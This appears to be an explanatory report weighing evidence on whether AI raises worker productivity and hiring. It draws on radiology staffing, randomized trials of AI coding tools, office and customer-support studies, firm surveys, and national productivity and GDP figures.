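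Payment and liability rules give hospitals another reason to keep radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Many malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses made by software alone, since one faulty program could harm patients in many hospitals at once. Huang says radiologists kept their jobs because the job's purpose goes beyond reading scans, but a hospital that can't get paid without a doctor's reading would need radiologists even if they only read scans.

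### What happens to the time AI saves

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists a lot of time comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. For half of the women, AI estimated cancer risk from each mammogram, and only one radiologist read those it rated as lower risk. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, versus 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

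An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced reading work by 44 percent, the medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026. With a saving like this, a clinic could screen the same number of women with 44 percent fewer readings, or it could keep all its readers busy with mammograms by screening 79 percent more women with the same number of readings.

A national screening program invites women of certain ages at fixed intervals. It won't screen 79 percent more women just because reading mammograms has become cheaper, unless health authorities widen the age range or shorten the intervals. Demand for screening therefore has low elasticity, at least in the short run. Sweden could move the spare radiologists to other scans that patients are waiting for, which would help them and fit Huang's story about backlogs. American clinics have less to gain from this method because usually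 only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

For radiology as a whole, the effect depends on how much of the job is reading scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the reading time and everything else took as long as before, each scan would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time. Hospitals would then need the same number of radiologists as before if scans increased by 22 percent, which would take about six years at the recent rate of growth. So the number of radiologists could hold steady or even rise while AI reduced the need for them, as long as AI spread slowly.

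The result is worse for radiologists who mostly read scans. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and hardly ever meet patients. If reading takes up 90 percent of their time and AI halves that time, the number of scans would have to rise by 82 percent to keep them all employed. Huang's distinction between task and purpose is a much weaker argument for their job security than for that of radiologists who do more than read scans.

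### Did the warnings scare doctors away?

Huang also blames Hinton's forecast for the shortage. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's advice to workers scared of AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that he told Fridman the "alarmist warning" had "scared people from doing this profession" and that "it did harm". This could explain the shortage only if training places had gone empty. If every place fills, other applicants replace those who were scared off, and the number of people who become radiologists stays the same.

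Radiology's trouble attracting trainees came before Hinton's warning. The share of programs that filled all their first-year places rose from 88.3 percent in 2014 to 93.4 percent in 2016 and 100 percent in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018). Futela, Malhotra and colleagues also found, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, when the warning should have had the most effect.

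The number of applicants to the main diagnostic radiology programs later fell, from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,759 in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), and to 1,741 in 2026, according to AuntMinnie (2026). Francis Deng, a radiologist who follows these figures, suggested that competition may have put off weaker candidates, since only about two-thirds of applicants got a place in 2023. He also suggested that students were unsure how AI would affect the specialty, especially after recent advances in language models that can interpret images.

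Surveys in other countries make the second reason plausible. *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence* found that about 28 percent of students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. *Knowledge and Perceptions of AI Among Medical Students in Morocco* found that 56 percent were not inclined to choose specialties that AI affects heavily. Students may not apply for the specialties they favor in a survey, but these shares are large enough to take seriously.

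Even so, applicants still outnumber places by hundreds. In 2026 the main programs filled 1,066 of their 1,083 places. Across all radiology programs, about 40 of some 1,500 places went unfilled in the main round, and programs can fill these later with applicants who missed out. If fear of AI accounted for all 40 and nobody took them later, the loss would be about 0.1 percent of the country's practicing radiologists, and it wouldn't be felt until around 2030, when those trainees would have qualified. The warnings can't have caused much of today's shortage, though they could do more harm if applications keep falling.

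According to Fortune (2026), Huang has since made the same argument about software engineers, saying it would be "hurtful" to put graduates off the field if the country turned out to need more of them. He may have a better case there, because nobody caps the number of people who can learn to program, so every student scared away is one fewer potential engineer.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

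Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine because they seemed to be in more danger from AI than almost anyone. Their survival should make us more confident about other jobs only if AI has had a real chance to replace them. So far it has mostly assisted them on a minority of scans, and doctors have nearly always had to make the final call.

There were a few exceptions before 2026. Mousa writes that the FDA had cleared IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes, to work without a doctor reading the image. In 2022 Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for AI that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. The approval covers 32 countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake,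 2026). The great majority of screening mammograms are normal, so this could save far more reading than the method in the Swedish trial. The savings will depend on how many screening programs adopt it and how often the software reaches the confidence needed to clear a mammogram by itself.

In the United States, pressure to replace radiologists with AI is coming from hospital managers as well as AI companies. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The AuntMinnie article that quotes Katz argues that AI is not ready for this. But Huang's account depends on hospital managers using the savings from AI to hire more radiologists, and Katz is describing using AI to replace them.

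AI is also starting to do more of the reading. On 30 November, Aidoc released results for First Read, which interprets images and drafts a full report instead of looking for a single finding. The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). First Read is still investigational, and a doctor still has to finish its drafts. Kimberly Powell, who heads Nvidia's healthcare business, said in late 2025 that the next generation of physical AI would make autonomous radiology exams possible (Radiology Business, 2025).

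## How much more do people get done with AI?

Software development is a better test of Huang's argument than radiology, because AI still does so little of the work in radiology. More than 70 percent of developers reported using AI every day in 2026, and Huang offered Nvidia's engineers as proof that a company can get more work done per employee and still hire. Researchers have also run large studies of customer support and office work.

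In the earlier example where AI took over 30 percent of the labor, each remaining hour of work produced 43 percent more. Few studies of individual workers have found a gain that large.

### Software developers in 2026

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check and add to the product. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Most of the developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the last months of the study came after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

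AI doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept rising as developers used AI more, to 46 percent by April 2026. Even this cautious main estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods cut the average effect of adoption from 42 percent to between 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably helped a lot, but the 46 percent figure is imprecise.

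A public target also gives developers an incentive to game it by splitting one change into several pull requests. They don't seem to have done this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, and they didn't measure the value of the additional code.

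All this code also needs review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, AI frees time for the remaining tasks, but here it sped up writing code and left people with more to review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble.

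Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about 10 percent of a developer's pay at Huang's average of $100,000 a year, which still looks cheap for a 46 percent gain. The company didn't limit how much AI developers could use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

Microsoft's engineers gained less. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the engineers' output after the company gave them Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. Between 5 January and 29 April 2026, early adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than a statistical model predicted from the output of colleagues who used neither agent (margin of error 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The engineers already had older AI tools, so this is the additional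 gain from agents. It showed no clear sign of fading. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

They also found that engineers merged 50 percent more in weeks when they used agents on at least five days than in weeks when they used none. But an engineer with a lot of code to write and few meetings will probably use an agent more that week, and would have merged more anyway, so this doesn't show that daily use raises output by half.

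### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Pull request counts are an imperfect measure of productivity because AI can change what people submit as well as how fast they work. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be allowed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems.

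Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, which Huang says every Nvidia engineer uses, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer with AI. The margin of error was wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, but economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 percent.

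The setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. He and colleagues found something similar at the software company, where AI raised output by 44 percent in newer projects. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

Inexperience with the tool may also have played a part. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor was faster with AI, though a single developer's result isn't much evidence either way. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the trial mainly measured the effect of still learning to use the tool. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience than those in this trial.

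METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were now 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster. Both results are compatible with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a gain of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

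These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

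### Feeling faster and being faster

The developers in the 2025 trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. They had expected it to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people to estimate their own gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

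AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work because it changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days, but if the dashboard wasn't important enough to build before, the gain in value is small. Huang's argument depends on the gain in value, since a company needs valuable work to pay new staff.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to respond. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public results from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have given too much weight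 to one surprising result.

Despite the gap, some people who feel faster may be right. At the software company, the large increase showed up in developers' records, not just in their estimates. But a manager who bases hiring on staff estimates of the time AI saves could be relying on numbers that are badly wrong, and AI might even be slowing the staff down.

Surveys are more useful for showing who thinks they benefit. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those who worked, 55 percent did not use AI regularly, while 33 percent used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If these reports are even roughly right, the average gain is a poor guide to what most workers gain.

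### Customer support and office work

The best-known study outside software tested very old AI in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) compared 5,172 support agents before and after their company gave them an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour with it. They got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from other changes, although the company didn't assign it at random.

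The assistant used a version of GPT-3, and the data begin in the fall of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). Support agents could ignore its suggestions. Current models can handle many conversations without a human agent, so the study is good evidence about the effects of AI advising support staff, but not of AI replacing them.

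*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger randomized trial, which followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts AI into email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The trial covered Copilot's first year, when the models were far weaker than today's.

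Giving people Copilot cut the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week on average. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access, the saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They also seemed to finish documents between 5 and 25 percent faster. A report on an earlier stage of the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, so they weren't saving time by ignoring messages.

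Time in meetings didn't change. Dillon and colleagues think this is because one person can decide to let AI summarize an email, but can't shorten a meeting unless the others agree. They also found that the firm someone worked for predicted their use of Copilot better than anything else they measured, perhaps because firms differed in training or management. At one firm, people with Copilot used it in 6 percent of weeks on average, and at another in 75 percent.

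A more recent survey suggests that this hasn't changed much. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users of AI say they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. These are the users' own estimates, but they agree with what Microsoft's software recorded two years earlier.

The most impressive figures come from early experiments with short, well-defined tasks. Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed. Becker and colleagues point out that the AI's training data probably included many similar examples. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, Cui and colleagues found that access to AI increased completed tasks by 26 percent, according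 to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

AI doesn't help with every task, even within one job. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that AI improved consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others. They called this uneven boundary a "jagged frontier". It has moved a long way since then, so their list of tasks is out of date, but it is still a problem for anyone who has to guess which side a new task is on.

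### Novices and experts

In customer support, beginners gained the most. In the 2023 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the AI assistant made novices and less skilled agents 34 percent more productive but had almost no effect on the most skilled. They suggest that it passed on the habits of the best agents, so people who already had those habits learned little from it. The most experienced agents' work got slightly worse. The early trials of writing and coding tools also found larger gains for people with less skill or experience.

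If AI lets beginners do work that once took years to learn, the occupation may have more jobs but lower pay, as happened with Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. That would be good for employers who are short of staff but less good for the experts.

Coding agents fit this pattern less clearly. At the software company, junior and senior engineers had similar gains. Managers gained the most, 86 percent, probably because AI let people who had written little code start contributing again. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that junior engineers and senior managers gained more than those in the middle. They also found a large gain for people in their first year at Microsoft, but they may simply have been settling in.

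When an agent writes whole programs, someone has to break the work into parts and check the result. One Microsoft developer thought agents suited senior people better because juniors "don't know what they don't know", but the juniors also merged more code with agents. The output figures don't measure whether the juniors understood that code, so a novice who accepts a bad answer looks as productive as one who accepts a good one.

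Higher-ranking workers may still get more of the benefit because they use AI more. Lazer and colleagues found that reported time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to have had good jobs already. So the people who could gain most from each hour with AI are not necessarily the people using it.

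### Is Huang right that AI makes people busier?

Huang told No Priors that although AI can do much of his typing, it often leaves him "more busy" because he can now take on more. Guo added, presumably exaggerating, that doctors in nuclear medicine were "working twenty hours a day" to do more research and see more patients.

Software developers have mostly used the time they save to produce more. At the company with the doubling target, they also worked slightly more. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of the total. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output.

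Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how many hours each day's work by 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 7 percent of their working days produced work that would have taken at least 12 hours. By the second quarter of 2026, that share had risen to 25 percent, and 8 percent of days produced at least 24 hours' worth, more than anyone could do unaided in a day. Epoch says this does not prove that AI caused the change. Developers who build a coding agent are also not typical of the people who use one.

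It is less clear that office workers get more done with AI. Regular users in the Copilot trial gained four more hours a week of uninterrupted time, but didn't write significantly more documents or take on new responsibilities. They may have done better work in those hours or taken it easier, but Microsoft's software recorded only what they did in its applications, not how hard they were thinking. National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* describes a later survey in which 27 percent of people who used AI at work said it had replaced some of their tasks, and 21 percent said they had taken on new ones because of it.

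The evidence on total hours conflicts. Dillon and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours or pay in Denmark, even though many people used them. But Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found longer hours in the United States. They used diaries in which more than 120,000 Americans recorded how they spent one day between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT came out, people in occupations with high AI exposure had less leisure, and their workweek grew by 3.75 hours relative to that of people in occupations with low exposure.

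That effect is too large to come only from people using AI. Jiang and colleagues measured exposure, not actual use, and their data end about a year after ChatGPT's release. Even in exposed occupations in Denmark, only 41 percent of workers had used ChatGPT at work by then. If the American share was similar, each user would have had to work about nine extra hours a week to produce the whole difference. Something else probably contributed, such as changes in office work after the pandemic.

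Their explanation of who works longer is more convincing than the number. They found larger increases in working hours where a few employers dominated the local job market, and where companies faced stiff competition and passed their gains on to customers. Workers in a weak position can't easily turn a productivity gain into time off. Huang has good reason to enjoy being busier because he owns a large stake in the company he runs, but an employee on a fixed salary may get more work for the same pay.

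Longer hours also fit poorly with Huang's case about hiring. If AI leads existing employees to work more, their employer gets more labor without filling vacancies, which would ease a labor shortage but not by creating jobs.

### Why faster workers don't settle the question of hiring

These studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, or the same people before and after they got it. They don't compare otherwise identical employers with and without AI, so they can't show how AI affects the number of people an employer employs. The Copilot trial also gave the tool to only a few people at each firm. The typical participant had one close coworker with it, which is not enough for a manager to reorganize a department.

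If customer support agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, a company can handle the same number of issues in 13 percent fewer hours. Customers usually ask for help because something has gone wrong, so they won't ask much more often just because agents work faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents with the AI assistant were less likely to quit, which leaves fewer vacancies to fill. For both reasons, the company may hire fewer people.

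The software company may be an example of the opposite. Output per developer roughly doubled, but the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, so about 50 percent more people must have been submitting code, as Huang would expect. Some of them may have been managers who had started coding again, though, and He and colleagues didn't try to estimate how many developers the company would have hired without AI. The company also sells customer support software to other businesses, and some of it includes AI. Even if AI did help the company hire more developers, they may be building products that let those businesses employ fewer support agents.

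## Have the gains reached company profits and national productivity?

Huang expects faster workers to lead to more hiring, which requires a company to turn the time AI saves into work that customers pay for. Many companies have to do this at once for the national economy to grow faster.

### How widely companies use AI

In the Census Bureau's survey, 25.0 percent of American establishments use AI, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), an article about Goldman Sachs's December update on AI adoption. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use "in any business function", so earlier figures aren't comparable. But Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, gives about 18 percent for the end of 2025, after the change, so adoption seems to have grown this year. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted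 six months ago.

These figures don't distinguish a business that runs its customer service on AI from one where someone occasionally drafts an email with it. In the Gallup survey that Kemp reported, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms either don't use AI very intensively or don't use it at all.

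Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. For the working paper *Firm Data on AI*, researchers asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of businesses used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the gap probably comes from company size, since most American establishments are small and large ones are more likely to use AI.

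### What companies report

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, however small. That share was the same as before, even though the models had improved greatly.

The McKinsey result is a problem for Huang's account of Nvidia, in which productivity produces profits and profits pay for growth. But it is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because a company can become more productive without becoming more profitable. If its competitors also use AI, they may all have to pass the savings on to customers. Profits then stay flat while prices fall, which must happen for the productivity effect to create jobs.

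More than 80 percent of firms in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The expected productivity gain is small, and Huang predicts the opposite effect on jobs.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives by the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks, is more favorable to Huang. Executives reported positive effects on productivity and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This supports Huang's second claim, because a company that uses AI to develop new products or win customers has a reason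 to hire. However, measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. The developers in METR's study also thought AI was helping them more than it was, so executives may be overestimating its benefits too.

Companies also increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence that the gains are real, because executives have an incentive to sound modern.

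Investors expect profits from the companies that supply AI. Economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those expectations aren't evidence of productivity gains elsewhere until Nvidia's customers earn a return on its chips.

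### The MIT report and the reply to it

The most famous evidence of disappointing returns is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

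The 95 percent figure is misleading. The report found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for specific business tasks, 20 percent had tried one in a pilot project, and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a clear benefit. Most of the 95 percent had therefore never run a pilot. About one in four of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software. The figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40 percent of organizations had deployed.

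The sample was small, and people who attend industry conferences aren't typical managers. The researchers also judged success partly by what users and executives told them, so they could have missed gains that nobody had measured. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, the kind of system the report recommends as the solution.

On No Priors, Gil brought up the study and asked whether the companies had reorganized, retrained people or built AI into their other software. Gil added that six months is too short to judge a project at a large company that plans a year ahead. Huang replied that large companies are "the slowest adopters of new technologies" and that the thirty or forty thousand startups working with AI are a better place to look. He suggested asking Cursor how coding was going and talking to OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' medical questions.

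Gil's objection is reasonable, but companies have now had more than a year since the MIT report, and the share that reported a profit effect to McKinsey didn't rise. Huang's suggestion has a bigger problem, because Cursor sells AI and its revenue is a cost to the businesses that buy from it. Rapid sales growth shows that customers expect AI to be worth the money, and those who keep renewing presumably still think so, but it doesn't show how much more they produce. OpenEvidence is free for doctors and earns money mainly from advertising, so its revenue is an even poorer guide to how much more its users get done. Asking startups also leaves out those that failed, and Huang's prediction about hiring concerns hospitals, factories and law firms, most of which are not startups.

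### What the national figures show

US labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3 percent. The change over a whole year is more useful because quarterly figures vary a lot. It was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

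The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that American productivity has also grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Growth has thus returned to its average since 1947 after a bad decade, and about half of the period since late 2019 had passed before companies had ChatGPT.

Carollo and colleagues therefore conclude that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, also rejects the idea of an AI miracle. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his calculation that the growth of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment can't explain. Mihov said in July that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. The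 strong third quarter came after that remark.

Other economists see signs of AI in the national productivity data. The aleximas newsletter's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* says that a large upward revision in March 2026 changed the evidence. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made that revision by lowering its estimate of hours worked, not by raising output, so the economy had not produced any more than previously thought. Hours are difficult to count, and The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns that immigration may be distorting the figures. If the surveys miss some immigrants' hours but the output data include what they produce, productivity looks too high.

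The strongest sign comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That is about six points above the sector's average of 7.68 percent since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. The extra six points would therefore make a large contribution to national productivity growth, about 0.4 points.

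But a data center produces a lot with very few staff. Filling new ones with servers raises the sector's output per worker even if AI doesn't make anyone better at their job. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to look at publishers and software firms separately from data centers.

AI could be producing real gains that can't be detected in these statistics. Suppose the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily each get 10 percent more done, and nobody else gains anything. If they are otherwise average workers, national output per hour rises by 1.6 percent. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.4 points a year, only twice as much as the March revision added to average growth in the current business cycle. The calculation also depends on people using all the time they save productively, a common assumption in such estimates, according to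 The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

### How much data centers add to GDP

Data-center construction can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes the construction itself. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, estimated this effect with the model Federal Reserve staff use to analyze policy. The model's 284 equations describe how households, businesses, government and financial markets respond to one another.

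Furman began with the rise in spending on data centers and their equipment above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of this extra spending went on imports, mainly computers, which add nothing to American GDP. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly the same as the model's estimate of the total effect. Unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower as a result.

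The accompanying boom in share prices makes people richer, so they spend more. Including this spending raises the estimated effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 points lower. The economy was already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which limit the effect by discouraging other investment, such as housing.

These results are much smaller than some earlier figures. Furman had calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But that was an accounting share, and he said at the time that other sectors would have grown more without the AI boom. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) credited AI investment and gains in technology stocks with about a third of growth in late 2025. That is a share of growth over a short period,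 whereas Furman's 0.6 percent is the difference in the size of the whole economy.

Furman estimates that an end to the boom would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which is well short of a recession. He warns that this estimate comes from just one model.

The estimate deliberately excludes any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks these have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had suggested that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Productivity rose by about 14 percent over that period, so AI would account for only a small part of the increase. For now, the building boom is better evidence for Huang's claim about skilled trades than for his claim that productive companies grow.

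### Why the gains might come later

Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises, tracing a J on a graph. Companies first have to put a lot of work into redesigning jobs, training people and reorganizing their data, and national statistics mostly don't count the result as output.

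Suppose a company with 100 employees moves five of them to reorganizing its work around AI. If each of the other 95 produces as much as before, output per employee falls by 5 percent. If the new system later makes everyone 10 percent more productive and the five return to their old work, output per employee is 10 percent higher than at the start.

According to Furman, most companies have not used AI on a large scale, some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, and perhaps 10 percent have already made substantial gains. He expects the others to catch up, and thinks companies use only a fraction of what existing models can do.

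The J-curve probably describes some companies well, but a large hidden national gain is harder to believe. To hide a 2 percent increase in productivity, companies would have to put about 2 percent of the country's labor, or the work of more than three million people, into this kind of preparation. Most companies hardly use AI, which is a simpler explanation for the small national effect.

Researchers could test the J-curve by following companies that adopted AI at different times and recording how many hours they spent on reorganization. If the theory is right, early adopters should fall behind similar companies and then overtake them, while companies that bought AI without changing how they work should gain little. Researchers would need figures from before adoption, because well-run companies may adopt AI earlier and also grow faster without it. Supporters of the theory should also say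 in advance when they expect the upturn, because otherwise they can treat every disappointing year as part of the dip.

### Low and high forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, whose task-based model appeared earlier, made the best-known low forecast in 2024. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks, AI would raise total factor productivity by only 0.66 percent over the decade.

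Wells contrasts this with Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Furman's forecast is in between. He told Yicai that he expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

| Forecast | Extra productivity growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points | AI takes over few tasks and saves little on each |
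| Executives in *Firm Data on AI* | About 0.5 points | Their companies' own expectations for three years |
| Furman | About 1 point | Many more companies learn to use AI well |
| Silicon Valley optimists | More than 8 points | AI does most work, including research |

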